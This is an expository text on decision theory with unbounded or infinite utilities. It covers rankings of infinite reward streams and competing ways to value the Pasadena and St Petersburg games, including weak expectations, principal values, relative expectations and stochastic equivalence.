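An agent that is unsure of its environment would also have to add such totals across hypotheses. Ord's method does not yet allow this, because it sums real numbers and some of the totals would be hyperreal. The online version gives an example with two directions of time or space in mind. The stream 1, 3, 5, … has the value ω². A world worth ω at every step is better at every step, yet it would seem to be worth ω × ω, which is also ω².

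### Improvement or indifference to order

Even when rewards come in a given order, an agent might want to be patient and not care when each one arrives. It can consistently ignore the order of any finite number of rewards, but ignoring order completely conflicts with preferring improvements.

Raising the first 0 in the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … to 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is better by the strong Pareto condition. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other. Matching the ones in order and the zeros in order turns the old stream into the new one without moving any reward more than two places. An agent that ignores all such rearrangements must therefore treat the improvement as worthless. Ord credits the general conflict to a 1998 paper by Luc Lauwers.

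An agent could adopt a weaker form of indifference and ignore only reshuffling within successive blocks of equal length, which makes 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … equally good. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) shows that this is compatible with strong Pareto. The ranking compares running totals on an ultrafilter under which the multiples of every whole number form a large set, so the totals after even steps, which are equal for these two streams, decide this case.

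Such a ranking has to violate stationarity. Suppose 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … are equally good. By stationarity, they remain equally good after a 0 is put in front of each, so 0, 1, 0, 1, … is as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Then 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is also as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, even though it has one more unit at the first step and is otherwise the same. In *Ordering infinite utility streams*, Lauwers (2009) also studies how far indifference to order can go without conflicting with Pareto. The largest groups of permissible rearrangements again involve free ultrafilters.

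### Why no one can write down a complete ranking

An agent's ranking of reward streams might have to meet only two conditions, strong Pareto and indifference to swapping any two rewards. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some ranking of all bounded streams meets both, but his proof uses the axiom of choice to order the streams that the conditions leave unranked. Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no such ranking can come from assigning each stream a real number. An agent that wants a single real-valued objective therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Discounting at a fixed rate gives up indifference to swaps. Banach limits give up strong Pareto, because they ignore improvements to finitely many rewards.

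Nor can anyone describe a suitable ranking explicitly. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proves this by looking at random streams. The argument is simplest for streams of 0s and 1s:

1. Generate two streams by separate fair coin tosses, and suppose that there is a definite probability that the first ranks above the second.
2. Swapping finitely many rewards within either stream does not change which one ranks higher. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, the probability must then be 0 or 1.
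3. Each stream has the same chance of ranking higher, so the probability is 0. The two streams are almost certainly equally good, and there must be some fixed stream that is exactly as good as almost every random one.
4. Flipping the first entry of a random stream produces another random stream, so both are almost certainly as good as the fixed stream. But one of the two has an extra unit and must be better, which is a contradiction.

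So the ranking does not assign a definite probability to this event. In technical terms it is non-measurable. The axioms sufficient for nearly all of classical analysis do not establish that non-measurable sets exist, so they cannot establish that such a ranking exists either. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove that a ranking defined by an explicit formula meets both conditions. Zame points out that the result applies equally to a perfectly patient agent. (The paper also contains a claim that almost all pairs of streams go without a strict ranking. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, refute it with a counterexample and confirm the other theorems.)

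Lauwers (2010) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. The proof starts with an endless list of times, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a stream whose reward switches between 1 and 0 at each of them. From the first switching time onwards, a second stream has 0 wherever the first has 1, and vice versa. A complete ranking determines whether the first stream is worse than the second. Lauwers shows that for any such list, however sparse, removing suitable times reverses the answer. A ranking that behaves like this defines a non-Ramsey set, another object whose existence requires the axiom of choice.

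Many agents do not need a complete ranking, because they only have to compare the streams their options can produce. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post, reports a result by Jonsson that limit-discounting can compare any two streams that arise in a Markov decision process with finitely many options at each step. For stationary policies in a finite process, this holds because their ranking settles as γ approaches 1. An agent that can change its policy over time may still face streams that limit-discounting cannot rank. If it can choose a reward of 0, 1/2 or 1 at every step, for example, it could produce the doubling runs or a constant 1/2, and the discounted totals of these two streams keep overtaking each other, by ever larger amounts, as γ rises to 1.

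## Orders taken from the payoffs, and comparison by differences

Hypotheses have no natural order, but their payoffs can be ordered by size. In 2014 Jeremy Gwiazda argued that when a game's series converges only conditionally, the right value is the sum of its contributions in increasing order of the payoffs' absolute values. The Pasadena payoffs already grow in size from one toss to the next, apart from a tie between the first gain and the first loss, so this order gives the familiar 0.69. Gwiazda rejects the more common argument for that value, that the sum should follow the order in which the game unfolds.

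Adding by stages and adding by size of payoff can give different values if the mechanism changes. A machine could replace the coin, working through numbered stages and either stopping or moving on at each one. It pays 2 at stage 1, with an overall probability of 1/2. At stages 2 to 5 the player loses 2, 4, 64/6 or 32, with probabilities 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. At stage 6 it pays 8/3 with probability 1/8, and the pattern of one gain followed by four losses continues. Adding by stages now gives 0 instead of 0.69. Adding by size of payoff still gives 0.69, because every payoff has the same probability as in the coin game.

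Outcomes can also be ordered by probability, and this order can differ from the order by payoff. Lauwers and Vallentyne treat each outcome as a point in a plane, with its probability on one axis and its payoff on the other. They add up the contributions inside a growing region that must have no gaps and stay symmetric. For the Pasadena game, every such region leads to 0.69. They then alter the game by dividing each gain into slightly different gains with smaller probabilities. For example, the gain of 2 becomes gains of 1.99 and 2.01 with probability 1/4 each, and the gain of 8/3 becomes eight nearby gains with probability 1/64 each. If the region grows by payoff alone, the value is still 0.69. If it also leaves out outcomes whose probability is below a threshold that shrinks towards zero, the divided gains enter late and the value is 0.35. They conclude that the value of the altered game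 is partly indeterminate.

A decent reason to order hypotheses by payoff rather than by probability is that an order based on probability depends on how finely the agent describes the world. The agent can split any hypothesis in two by including the result of an unrelated coin toss. Each new hypothesis has half the original probability but the same payoff.

### The average of many plays

In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), Kenny Easwaran arrived at the same value for the Pasadena game by considering repeated plays. Suppose someone plays a game m times independently and averages the payoffs. The game's weak expectation is the number v, if one exists, such that for any positive margin, the probability that the average lies within that margin of v approaches 1 as m grows. Easwaran suggested that a single play might reasonably be worth v as well. Someone who keeps paying slightly more than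 v per play will very probably end up behind, and someone who pays slightly less will very probably end up ahead.

A strong expectation requires more: the averages must converge to v with probability 1. A game has a finite strong expectation only if its contributions converge absolutely, so the Pasadena game has none. Easwaran proved that if someone plays it forever, the average will almost certainly reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. But such excursions become rare. After a million plays, there is about a 6% chance that some single play has won or lost more than a million units, enough to move the average by more than 1. That chance falls slowly as the number of plays grows.

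Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, take from the probability theorist William Feller an exact test for a finite weak expectation. Let X be the payoff of the game, and let Eₜ be its expectation when every payoff larger than t in absolute value counts as 0. The game has the weak expectation v exactly when

- t × P(|X| > t) goes to 0 as t grows, and
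- Eₜ approaches v as t grows.

The first requirement is the weak-law condition. It limits how probable very large payoffs can be.

A short argument explains why the two requirements are enough. Play the game m times and change any payoff larger than m in absolute value to 0. The probability that this changes anything is at most m × P(|X| > m), which goes to 0. After the change, the average payoff has expectation Eₘ, and its variance is at most

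(1/m) ∫₀ᵐ 2t P(|X| > t) dt

This is twice the average of t × P(|X| > t) over all cutoffs t up to m, so it also goes to 0. So the average payoff is very likely to be close to Eₘ, which approaches v.

In the Pasadena game, the payoffs grow in size with the number of tosses, so a cutoff at t leaves a partial sum of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. As the cutoff rises, the partial sums approach ln 2, about 0.69.

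| Cutoff t | Pasadena outcomes counted | Pasadena value with the cutoff | t × P(larger payoff), Pasadena | t × P(larger payoff), both St Petersburg games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | tosses 1 to 5 | 0.783 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 100 | tosses 1 to 9 | 0.746 | 0.20 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | tosses 1 to 13 | 0.730 | 0.12 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000 | tosses 1 to 24 | 0.673 | 0.06 | 1.91 |

The Pasadena game meets the weak-law condition. If toss n is the first whose payoff exceeds the cutoff in size, the probability of exceeding the cutoff is 2^−(n−1). The cutoff is below 2ⁿ/n, so the cutoff times this probability is less than 2/n, which goes to zero as the cutoff grows. In the St Petersburg game and its alternating version, the payoff on toss n is 2ⁿ in size, and the same product stays between 1 and 2 as the cutoff grows, so neither game has a finite weak expectation.

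### Why these values add up

If options X and Y have weak expectations a and b, then the option that pays both has weak expectation a + b. Its average over m plays is the average of X plus the average of Y. This sum can differ from a + b by more than a given margin only if the average of X differs from a, or the average of Y differs from b, by more than half that margin. The probability of that goes to 0 as m grows. The argument works however the two payoffs are linked, for instance if both depend on the same coin.

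Doubling every payoff doubles an option's value. If one option's payoff is at least as high as another's under every hypothesis, its averages are never lower, so its value is never lower either. If its payoff is also higher under some hypothesis with positive probability, its value is strictly higher, because the difference between the two options has a value of at least that improvement times the hypothesis's probability. When the sum of the contributions converges absolutely, the weak expectation equals the ordinary expected utility.

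Weak expectations also give sensible values to lotteries between options. The earlier option that yields 10 units with probability 0.99 and a Pasadena game with probability 0.01 has no expected utility, but its weak expectation is 9.9 + 0.01 × 0.69, or about 9.907.

The weak expectation also depends only on the probabilities of the payoffs, since these determine how the average of independent plays behaves. The agent can reorder its hypotheses, split them, merge those with equal payoffs or add impossible ones without changing the value. The weak expectation is the strongest positive result for an agent with unbounded utilities, because it gives some conditionally convergent sums a value that doesn't depend on how the terms are listed, obeys the ordinary rules of expectation for finite combinations of options and agrees with expected utility wherever expected utility is defined.

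No regular summation method can ignore order, as the rearrangements of the Pasadena series showed. That proof does not apply to weak expectations, because they use probabilities and payoffs separately, while a summation method uses only their products. Consider a coin game that pays 2, −2, −2, −8/3, −4 and 64/3 if it ends after one to six tosses, respectively. Its contributions are 1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/6, −1/8 and 1/3, and they continue as the Pasadena contributions rearranged so that four losses follow each gain. The two games therefore have exactly the same collection of contributions, but a player could tell them apart by their payoffs. The sizes of the payoffs put the contributions in different orders, so this game has a weak expectation of 0 and the Pasadena game has one of 0.69.

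The rules of expectation can still fail for lotteries with infinitely many branches. The outcomes of the Pasadena game can be divided into groups, each with one gain and four losses: tosses 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, then tosses 3, 10, 12, 14 and 16, and so on. One draw can then choose the group and another the outcome within it, with the same overall probabilities as the original game. If each group's second draw is replaced with a sure payment equal to its expected payoff, the groups contribute −0.042, 0.016, 0.007 and so on, a series that converges absolutely to 0. Each replacement is fair, but together they lower the value from 0.69 to 0.

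Vallentyne and Lauwers disagree about such cases. Vallentyne finds weak expectations compelling in general, while Lauwers accepts them only for lotteries settled by a single draw.

### Neglecting small probabilities

Sprenger and Heesen argue that a weak expectation cannot by itself determine the price of a game. However many times someone plays the Pasadena game, the average still has no expectation, because a tiny probability of an enormous payoff remains. The average is near 0.69 only with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε. The player must therefore neglect outcomes with a total probability of ε to treat 0.69 as the price.

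They then ask why the player should neglect those outcomes in particular. Suppose the player instead neglects only the worst averages, again with total probability below ε, by changing them to 0. This limits the losses but not the gains, so the price is infinite. If the player neglects only the best averages, the price is minus infinity. Choosing what to neglect can produce any price in between, just as choosing the order of summation did.

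Sprenger and Heesen anticipate the response that the player should neglect large gains and large losses evenly. They call it question-begging, since nobody has shown that this choice is privileged.

The weak-law condition answers part of this objection. Suppose the player counts losses up to t but gains up to 2t. The extra gains contribute at most 2t × P(|X| > t), which goes to 0 as t grows, so the value is unchanged. The same holds for any fixed ratio between the two cutoffs. The ratio must grow without limit to change the value. If the player counts losses up to t and gains up to t², the gains included extend to about twice as many tosses as the losses, and the Pasadena game is worth 1.04.

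Easwaran could also reply that the definition of a weak expectation takes every outcome into account and picks the number around which the averages concentrate, without first choosing what to neglect. For the Pasadena game, the only such number is 0.69. This is a good reply about a long series of plays, but it gives less support to the price of a single play, where there is no average to concentrate. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that weak expectations can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth.

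Sprenger and Heesen think weak expectations do have a role if utility is bounded. They treat the payoffs as money and consider a group of people whose utility functions are continuous, bounded and always increasing in money. They prove that for any game with a weak expectation v, the sum each person would accept in place of the average of m plays approaches v as m grows. The proof uses little more than the definition of a weak expectation, which implies that for large m the average is close to v with probability at least 1 − ε. Because utility is bounded, the remaining outcomes can change expected utility by at most an amount proportional to ε.

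The theorem is consistent with people valuing a single play differently. If someone's utility for x units of money is x/(1 + |x|), one play of the Pasadena game is worth as much to them as a sure 0.29 units. For someone whose utility is x/(10 + |x|), which flattens more slowly, one play is worth 0.61 units. Both people value the average of very many plays at close to 0.69 units. But the theorem gives no reason for an agent with unbounded utility to adopt weak expectations, and an agent with bounded utility already has an ordinary expected utility for every option.

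### Cutoffs without repeated plays

*Making Do Without Expectations* (Bartha 2016) proves that some games resembling Pasadena have no weak expectation. *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (Easwaran 2014) had already made a stronger proposal, which keeps the cutoffs but drops the repeated plays. It defines the principal value of a game as the limit of Eₜ as the cutoff t grows, without requiring that t × P(|X| > t) go to 0. According to Meacham, this gives a satisfactory answer for Bartha's example.

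On its own, the principal value can depend on where the utility scale has its zero. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a symmetric St Petersburg game in which the player gains or loses 4 with probability 1/4 each, 8 with probability 1/8 each, and so on. Every cutoff gives a total of 0, because equal gains and losses enter together. Adding one unit to every payoff makes the game better, but the pairs become 5 and −3, 9 and −7, 17 and −15. Some cutoffs now include a loss without the matching gain, so the total keeps moving between values near 0 and values near 1, and the better game has no principal value.

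Easwaran therefore adds a condition of stable tails. For some ε above zero, the difference between (t − ε) × P(|X| > t − ε) and (t + ε) × P(|X| > t + ε) must go to 0 as t grows. Adding a constant to every payoff then adds the same constant to the principal value. Any game that meets the weak-law condition has stable tails, because each product goes to 0. The symmetric St Petersburg game does not have stable tails, because a slight change in the cutoff can include a payoff large enough to matter despite its low probability.

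The Agnesi game, which Wilkinson uses as an example, has stable tails but no weak expectation. Its payoff can be any real number x, with probability density 1/(π(1 + x²)). The density is symmetric around 0, so the principal value is 0. But t × P(|X| > t) approaches 2/π as t grows, and a weak expectation requires it to approach 0. The average payoff doesn't converge with repeated play, because the average of any number of plays has the same distribution as a single play.

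This extra reach has a price, since principal values do not always add up. Let M be a random amount that exceeds t with probability 1/t, for every t from 1 upwards, and let a fair three-way draw choose A, B or C. One bet pays M on A, costs M on B and pays nothing on C. Another pays M on A, costs M on C and pays nothing on B. Each bet is symmetric, so its principal value is 0. Someone who holds both receives 2M on A and loses M on B or C. With a cutoff at t, this is worth

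(2/3) ln(t/2) − (2/3) ln t = −(2/3) ln 2

or about −0.46. All three gambles have stable tails. An agent that used principal values would think each bet fair and the pair a clear loss, which cannot happen with weak expectations.

### When the cutoff values do not settle

Some games meet the weak-law condition but have no weak expectation because Eₜ does not converge. In the earlier variant of the Pasadena game, for example, the payoffs have the same sizes as Pasadena's but come in ever longer runs of gains and losses, and Eₜ keeps oscillating.

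Vallentyne and Lauwers give such a game an interval instead of a number. The lower end is the highest value that the average payoff over many plays will almost surely reach or exceed, and the upper end is the lowest value that the average will almost surely not exceed. (More exactly, the probabilities approach 1 for every value just inside those limits.) The variant's interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. An agent can therefore prefer the variant to nothing, and a sure unit to the variant, even though the game has no Cesàro or Abel sum.

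They also allow infinite weak expectations, which a small change in the payoffs can produce. If the organisers raise every Pasadena gain by 1% and leave the losses alone, the game's value jumps from 0.69 to plus infinity. The extra gains sum to infinity, although they add less than one unit until the cutoff admits more than 10⁸⁶ tosses. Raising the losses by 1% instead gives minus infinity. An agent that slightly misestimated the payoffs could therefore be wrong about the value by an infinite amount.

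### Comparing options by their differences

Both St Petersburg games fail the weak-law condition, but an agent can still compare options that involve them. In relative expectation theory, which Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008, the agent subtracts the utility of one option from that of the other under each hypothesis, then takes the expectation of the difference. This ranks Altadena one unit above Pasadena, and the St Petersburg game with an extra unit on every prize one unit above the original.

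The theory can also compare games when neither pays more in every case. Vallentyne and Lauwers consider a version of the St Petersburg game that pays 1.8 instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads, but one extra unit otherwise. Both versions have infinite expected utility, but the expected difference between their payoffs is −0.1 + 0.5, so the altered version is worth 0.4 more.

But relative expectations depend on which outcomes of the two games occur together. Suppose the Altadena and Pasadena games use different coins. Each hypothesis must then specify the results of both games, and any outcome of one can occur with any outcome of the other. The positive differences and the negative differences both have infinite totals, so the theory can't compare the games. Meacham finds this implausible, since the choice of coin should not matter to someone who cares only about the payoffs.

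Colyvan and Alan Hájek later suggested pairing outcomes that have the same probability, so that three tosses of one coin would correspond to three tosses of the other. Meacham replies that a tiny bias in one coin would break this match, although it should hardly affect the choice. In *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, McCutcheon (2019) proposes further changes to Colyvan and Hájek's version.

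Meacham's own remedy is to rank each option's outcomes from worst to best. The theory, which Meacham calls difference minimizing theory, then compares the two options position by position. The worst 1% of one option's probability lines up with the worst 1% of the other's, the next 1% with the next 1%, and so on. In symbols, if A(x) is the utility at position x in the ranking of option A, and B(x) is the same for option B, the value of A over B is

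∫₀¹ (A(x) − B(x)) dx

Meacham illustrates this with two bets on tails. The big bet wins or loses 2, and a friend who hears of it will toss a coin that lands tails two times in three. The small bet wins or loses 1 on a fair coin. Over the worst third of the ranking, the big bet yields −2 and the small bet −1. Over the next sixth, the big bet yields 2 and the small bet −1, and over the best half, the big bet yields 2 and the small bet 1. Weighted by probability, the differences add up to −1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2/3, which equals the difference in ordinary expected utility. Colyvan's theory does not apply here because the probability of tails depends on which bet is chosen.

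With two separate coins, the ranked outcomes of Altadena are still exactly one unit above those of Pasadena, so the difference is worth 1. The same is true of the St Petersburg game and its improved version. Meacham also applies Easwaran's cutoffs to the differences, which makes Pasadena worth 0.69 more than nothing.

Vallentyne and Lauwers keep Colyvan's pairing by hypothesis but replace the expectation of the difference with its weak expectation or its interval. Their method can compare Altadena and Pasadena when the games use separate coins, because weak expectations add. It also ranks a game that pays the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff for the same coin 0.69 above the St Petersburg game alone. They tentatively suggest that no further comparisons are sound.

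| Options compared | Colyvan | Weak expectations | Vallentyne and Lauwers | Meacham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altadena and Pasadena, same coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Altadena and Pasadena, separate coins | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| St Petersburg plus one unit and St Petersburg, same coin | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| St Petersburg plus one unit and St Petersburg, separate coins | none | none | none | 1 |
| Pasadena and nothing | none | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
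| Alternating St Petersburg and nothing | none | none | none | none |

The two later theories disagree about options with the same probabilities of the same payoffs. Suppose two St Petersburg games have doubled prizes, but one pays only if an extra coin lands heads and the other only if it lands tails. Meacham's theory implies that they are equally good, because their ranked outcomes are identical. Vallentyne and Lauwers hold that they are incomparable, because the difference between them is as badly behaved as the symmetric St Petersburg game. Meacham's answer follows from stochastic equivalence, but there is an argument that this principle conflicts with other plausible rules when utilities are unbounded.

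None of these theories gives the alternating St Petersburg game a value. An agent could apply Cesàro summation to the contributions in order of payoff, which gives 1/2 if the list contains only payoffs that can occur. If the list instead includes every whole number, as in Ord's hyperreal sums, the zeros for payoffs that can't occur leave the series with no Cesàro or Abel sum. Sorting by payoff therefore stops the result from depending on how the agent lists its hypotheses, but the result still depends on whether the list includes those zeros.

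### The universal agent's payoffs

De Blanc's theorems imply that if a universal agent's utility is computably unbounded, infinitely many of its contributions are at least 1 in absolute value. That alone rules out a finite weak expectation. Take a hypothesis with probability p and utility u for which p|u| is at least 1, and place the cutoff at t = |u|/2. The chance of a payoff larger than t is at least p, so

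t × P(|X| > t) ≥ (|u|/2) × p ≥ 1/2

There are infinitely many such hypotheses, and their probabilities sum to at most 1, so the probabilities must shrink to zero. The utilities therefore grow without limit, and the product is at least 1/2 at arbitrarily large cutoffs, so the weak-law condition fails.

The stable-tails condition fails for the same reason. When the cutoff moves from just below |u| to just above it, the probability of a larger payoff falls by at least p, and the quantity that should barely change drops by about p|u| or more. So the agent's options have no finite value under Easwaran's later proposal either.

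An action that fails the weak-law condition has no finite weak expectation, but it may still have an infinite one. If utility is bounded below, every action has an infinite weak expectation, so the agent again has no ranking. Vallentyne and Lauwers would subtract the utilities of the left and right buttons. The contributions to this difference are at least 1 infinitely often and at most −1 infinitely often, so the difference has no finite weak expectation. Its weak expectation could in principle be infinite, which would make one button infinitely better, but not if the agent's prior and utility treat the two buttons alike. In that case, the average difference would be just as likely to exceed any number k as to fall below −k, and the two probabilities cannot both approach 1.

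Meacham's ranking of outcomes does better in that special case, because it ranks two buttons equally when they give every utility the same probability. But the universal prior does not guarantee identical probabilities, because the weights it gives a hypothesis and its mirror image, with left and right exchanged, agree only up to a constant factor. If the weights are p and p/2 and the utility at stake is u, the two contributions differ by pu/2, which is enormous for the agent's largest contributions. The comparison has a finite value only if the probabilities of very large utilities match almost perfectly for both buttons, and how closely they match depends on the programming language in which the agent writes its hypotheses.

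Wilkinson reaches a similar conclusion about moral choices without assuming a universal prior. He thinks our evidence supports a probability distribution for the total value of the future under which several existing extensions of expected value theory cannot compare the options people face in practice. He argues that a stronger extension may be able to compare them.

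## Whether preferences can ignore labels and encodings

Weak expectations give the Pasadena game the same value however the agent lists its hypotheses. But that value depends on the agent's probabilities, and a universal agent's probabilities depend on the programming language in which it writes its hypotheses. Ignoring how a problem is written down can therefore mean several things, some much harder for an agent to satisfy than others.

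### Four demands

| Demand | What can change without affecting preferences |
|---|---|
| Indifference to listing order | the order in which the agent lists its hypotheses |
| Stochastic equivalence | which hypotheses bring which payoffs, if every payoff keeps its probability |
| Expected Isomorphism | the probabilities and payoffs, if the collection of contributions stays the same |
| Independence of encoding | the programming language behind the prior |

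An agent that ignores listing order can still care which hypothesis brings which payoff. For example, Colyvan's relative expectations do not depend on listing order, but they can compare Altadena with Pasadena only if both games use the same coin.

Stochastic equivalence rules out preferences that depend on labels. Meacham gives the example of two gambles that differ only in whether they pay in dollars or pounds, or whether they use coins or dice. If both have the same probabilities of the same utilities, they must be equally good. For the options they cover, weak expectations meet this requirement and also ignore listing order.

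Meacham rejects a stronger principle, which he calls Expected Isomorphism. Two options meet its condition if their contributions can be paired one to one so that each pair is equal. For example, a one-in-ten chance of 10 units and a guaranteed single unit each contribute 1. The principle is harmless when there are finitely many hypotheses, because equal contributions then have equal sums. It matters here because a summation method uses only contributions, so if such a method gave the same value in every order, it would satisfy Expected Isomorphism.

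These three demands take the agent's prior as given. Independence of encoding is different, because a new programming language changes the prior itself.

### Why contributions alone are not enough

Meacham shows that Expected Isomorphism can conflict with preferring an option that is better under every hypothesis. The table shows the middle of a list of hypotheses that continues endlessly in both directions.

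| Probability | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of option A | −32 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Contribution | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff of option B | −48 | −16 | −2 | 0 | 16 |
| Contribution | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Every integer appears exactly once among each option's contributions. Expected Isomorphism therefore makes the options equally good, although A has higher utility under every hypothesis. Each hypothesis contributes exactly 1 to the expected difference, so A is infinitely better by Colyvan's theory.

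A short proof shows that a large class of rules cannot keep the principle even for contributions that shrink to zero. Suppose a rule is linear, gives absolutely convergent series their ordinary sums, and never changes a value when the contributions are reordered. Suppose it also gives a finite value H to the contributions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, padded with infinitely many zeros, which stand for hypotheses under which the option has utility 0.

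1. Halving every contribution gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, again with infinitely many zeros. By linearity, this list is worth H/2.
2. Now go back to the original list and replace 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on with zeros. This leaves 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, with infinitely many zeros. It is a reshuffling of the halved list, so it is also worth H/2.
3. The terms that step 2 removed, 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, must be worth the remaining H/2.
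4. Reshuffle the lists from steps 2 and 3 so that 1 is in the same place as 1/2, 1/3 in the same place as 1/4, and so on. Subtracting one from the other must give a list worth H/2 − H/2 = 0. But the differences are 1/2, 1/12, 1/30 and so on, which converge absolutely to ln 2, about 0.69.

This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists. The zeros matter in step 2, because without them the halved list would have no zeros and the other list would have infinitely many. The earlier argument from Riemann's theorem covered only regular methods, but this proof also covers methods that are not regular, because it never uses the ordinary sum of a conditionally convergent series.

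Setting H to plus infinity stops the proof at step 3, because H − H/2 is then undefined. This is a natural choice, since the terms 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all gains and their total is infinite. But a similar argument works for the Pasadena game, where an infinite value is much less natural.

Suppose a balanced list has gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, losses of the same sizes, and infinitely many zeros. Reversing every sign only reorders this list, so its value equals its own negative and must be 0. Raising the gains to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on turns the list into the Pasadena contributions and adds ln 2, so the Pasadena game must be worth about 0.69.

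Doubling every entry in the balanced list gives gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and losses of the same sizes. The doubled list is still worth 0. We can add the Pasadena contributions to it so that the Pasadena gains of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on cancel the losses of the same size, and the Pasadena losses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on halve the gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This leaves the original balanced list, which is worth 0. The Pasadena game must therefore be worth 0 as well as 0.69, which is impossible.

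A linear rule that gives the Pasadena game a finite value must therefore use more than the contributions. Weak expectations also use the sizes of the payoffs, which an agent has no obvious reason to ignore.

### Three gambles with the same probabilities

Stochastic equivalence is harder to give up, but it too conflicts with other plausible rules. In 2009, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved this with gambles based on the St Petersburg game. Meacham gives a simplified version with prizes half as large as those below.

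Let X be the prize in the St Petersburg game. Gambles Y and Z also depend on one toss of a second fair coin. Y pays 2X if that coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, while Z pays 2 on heads and 2X on tails.

| First heads on toss | Second coin | Probability | X | Y | Z | Y + Z − 2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | tails | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | heads | 1/8 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
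| 2 | tails | 1/8 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | heads | 1/16 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | tails | 1/16 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

Y pays 2 whenever the second coin lands tails, which has probability 1/2. It pays 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Y therefore has the same payoff probabilities as the St Petersburg game, and so does Z. Yet Y and Z together always pay 2 more than twice X.

Gambles with a finite expected utility can't behave like this. If X, Y and Z all had the same finite expectation, the expectation of Y + Z − 2X would be 0, not 2. Giving all three the value plus infinity avoids the contradiction, but only because infinity plus 2 is still infinity. Ord's infinite values do reflect the extra 2 units if his sum runs over payoffs, because doubling the prizes of X then does not quite double its value.

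The proof itself doesn't need numerical values. It uses four premises about preference, where being indifferent between two options means preferring neither:

- Preference is transitive, and so is indifference.
- If an agent is indifferent between two options, it is also indifferent between nothing and the gamble that pays the difference between them.
- An option is better if it pays more under every hypothesis, by at least some fixed amount.
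- Stochastic equivalence holds.

By stochastic equivalence, the agent is indifferent between X, Y and Z. By the premise about differences, it is then indifferent between Y − X and nothing, and between X − Z and nothing. Since indifference is transitive, it is also indifferent between Y − X and X − Z. By the premise about differences again, it is indifferent between (Y − X) − (X − Z) and nothing. But that gamble equals Y + Z − 2X, which yields 2 whatever happens, so the agent must prefer it to nothing.

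We have to give up at least one premise. Seidenfeld and colleagues suggest giving up stochastic equivalence, as do Lauwers and Vallentyne, and there is a decent argument for doing so. Suppose the agent learns that the first coin landed heads on toss 3, so that X pays 8. Then Y pays 16 or 2 with equal probability, which averages 9, or 1 more than X. Y has the same advantage for every other toss number. An agent that follows these comparisons would prefer Y to X, even though both have the same probabilities of the same payoffs.

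The theorems in the forum post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* start from preferences over probability distributions, so they assume stochastic equivalence. In a comment, the post's author recommends that anyone with unbounded utilities reject this starting point.

### Meacham's defence

Meacham keeps stochastic equivalence because nothing besides probabilities and utilities seems relevant to getting what one wants. If someone cares only about money, neither the mechanism that produces the money nor the shape of the decision tree should matter. Nicholas Smith denies that the probabilities and utilities of a bet's outcomes should entirely determine how much an agent values it.

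Keeping the principle has odd consequences. Suppose someone holding a ticket for the St Petersburg game can bet the prize, double or nothing, on a fair coin. The new gamble has the same payoffs and probabilities as the old one, except that it pays 0 instead of 2 half the time. Under Meacham's theory, it is therefore worth 1 unit less, and the holder should refuse the bet, although the odds look fair. There are two such bets, one that doubles on heads and one that doubles on tails. Averaging their payoffs gives the original game, so the average of two gambles can be better than either.

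Meacham replies that ordinary intuitions about double or nothing fail when there are infinitely many bets. Suppose an agent stakes a sure payment of 1 unit on a fair coin, for 2 or nothing. If the agent wins, it stakes the 2 units for 4 or nothing, and so on forever. Every bet is fair, but with probability 1 the agent eventually loses one and is left with nothing. This is a good reply, because people who reject stochastic equivalence also have to accept that infinitely many fair replacements can change an option's value.

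To escape the contradiction, Meacham rejects the premise that indifference is transitive. An agent who prefers neither of two options may consider them equally good, or may just have no basis for ranking them. In the second case, indifference need not be transitive. For example, Meacham's theory gives no basis for ranking either of the gambles Y − X and X − Z against getting nothing, because both combine unlimited gains and losses of the St Petersburg kind. But Y − X is better than X − Z, because it pays exactly 2 more under every hypothesis.

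The defence works, but it leaves some options unranked. It also means that equality between two options does not carry over to their difference. The theory ranks X and Y as equally good but does not determine whether someone with no other bets should accept Y − X.

This creates a problem for an agent that values its bets one at a time. If it holds Y and Z, it will consider it fair to exchange each for a ticket that pays the same as X. After both exchanges it holds 2X, which pays 2 units less than Y + Z under every hypothesis. An agent can avoid this loss by comparing its total payoffs rather than the individual bets.

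An agent with unbounded utilities can therefore keep stochastic equivalence if it does not need a complete ranking. Finite weak expectations avoid the conflict because they do not cover the St Petersburg game.

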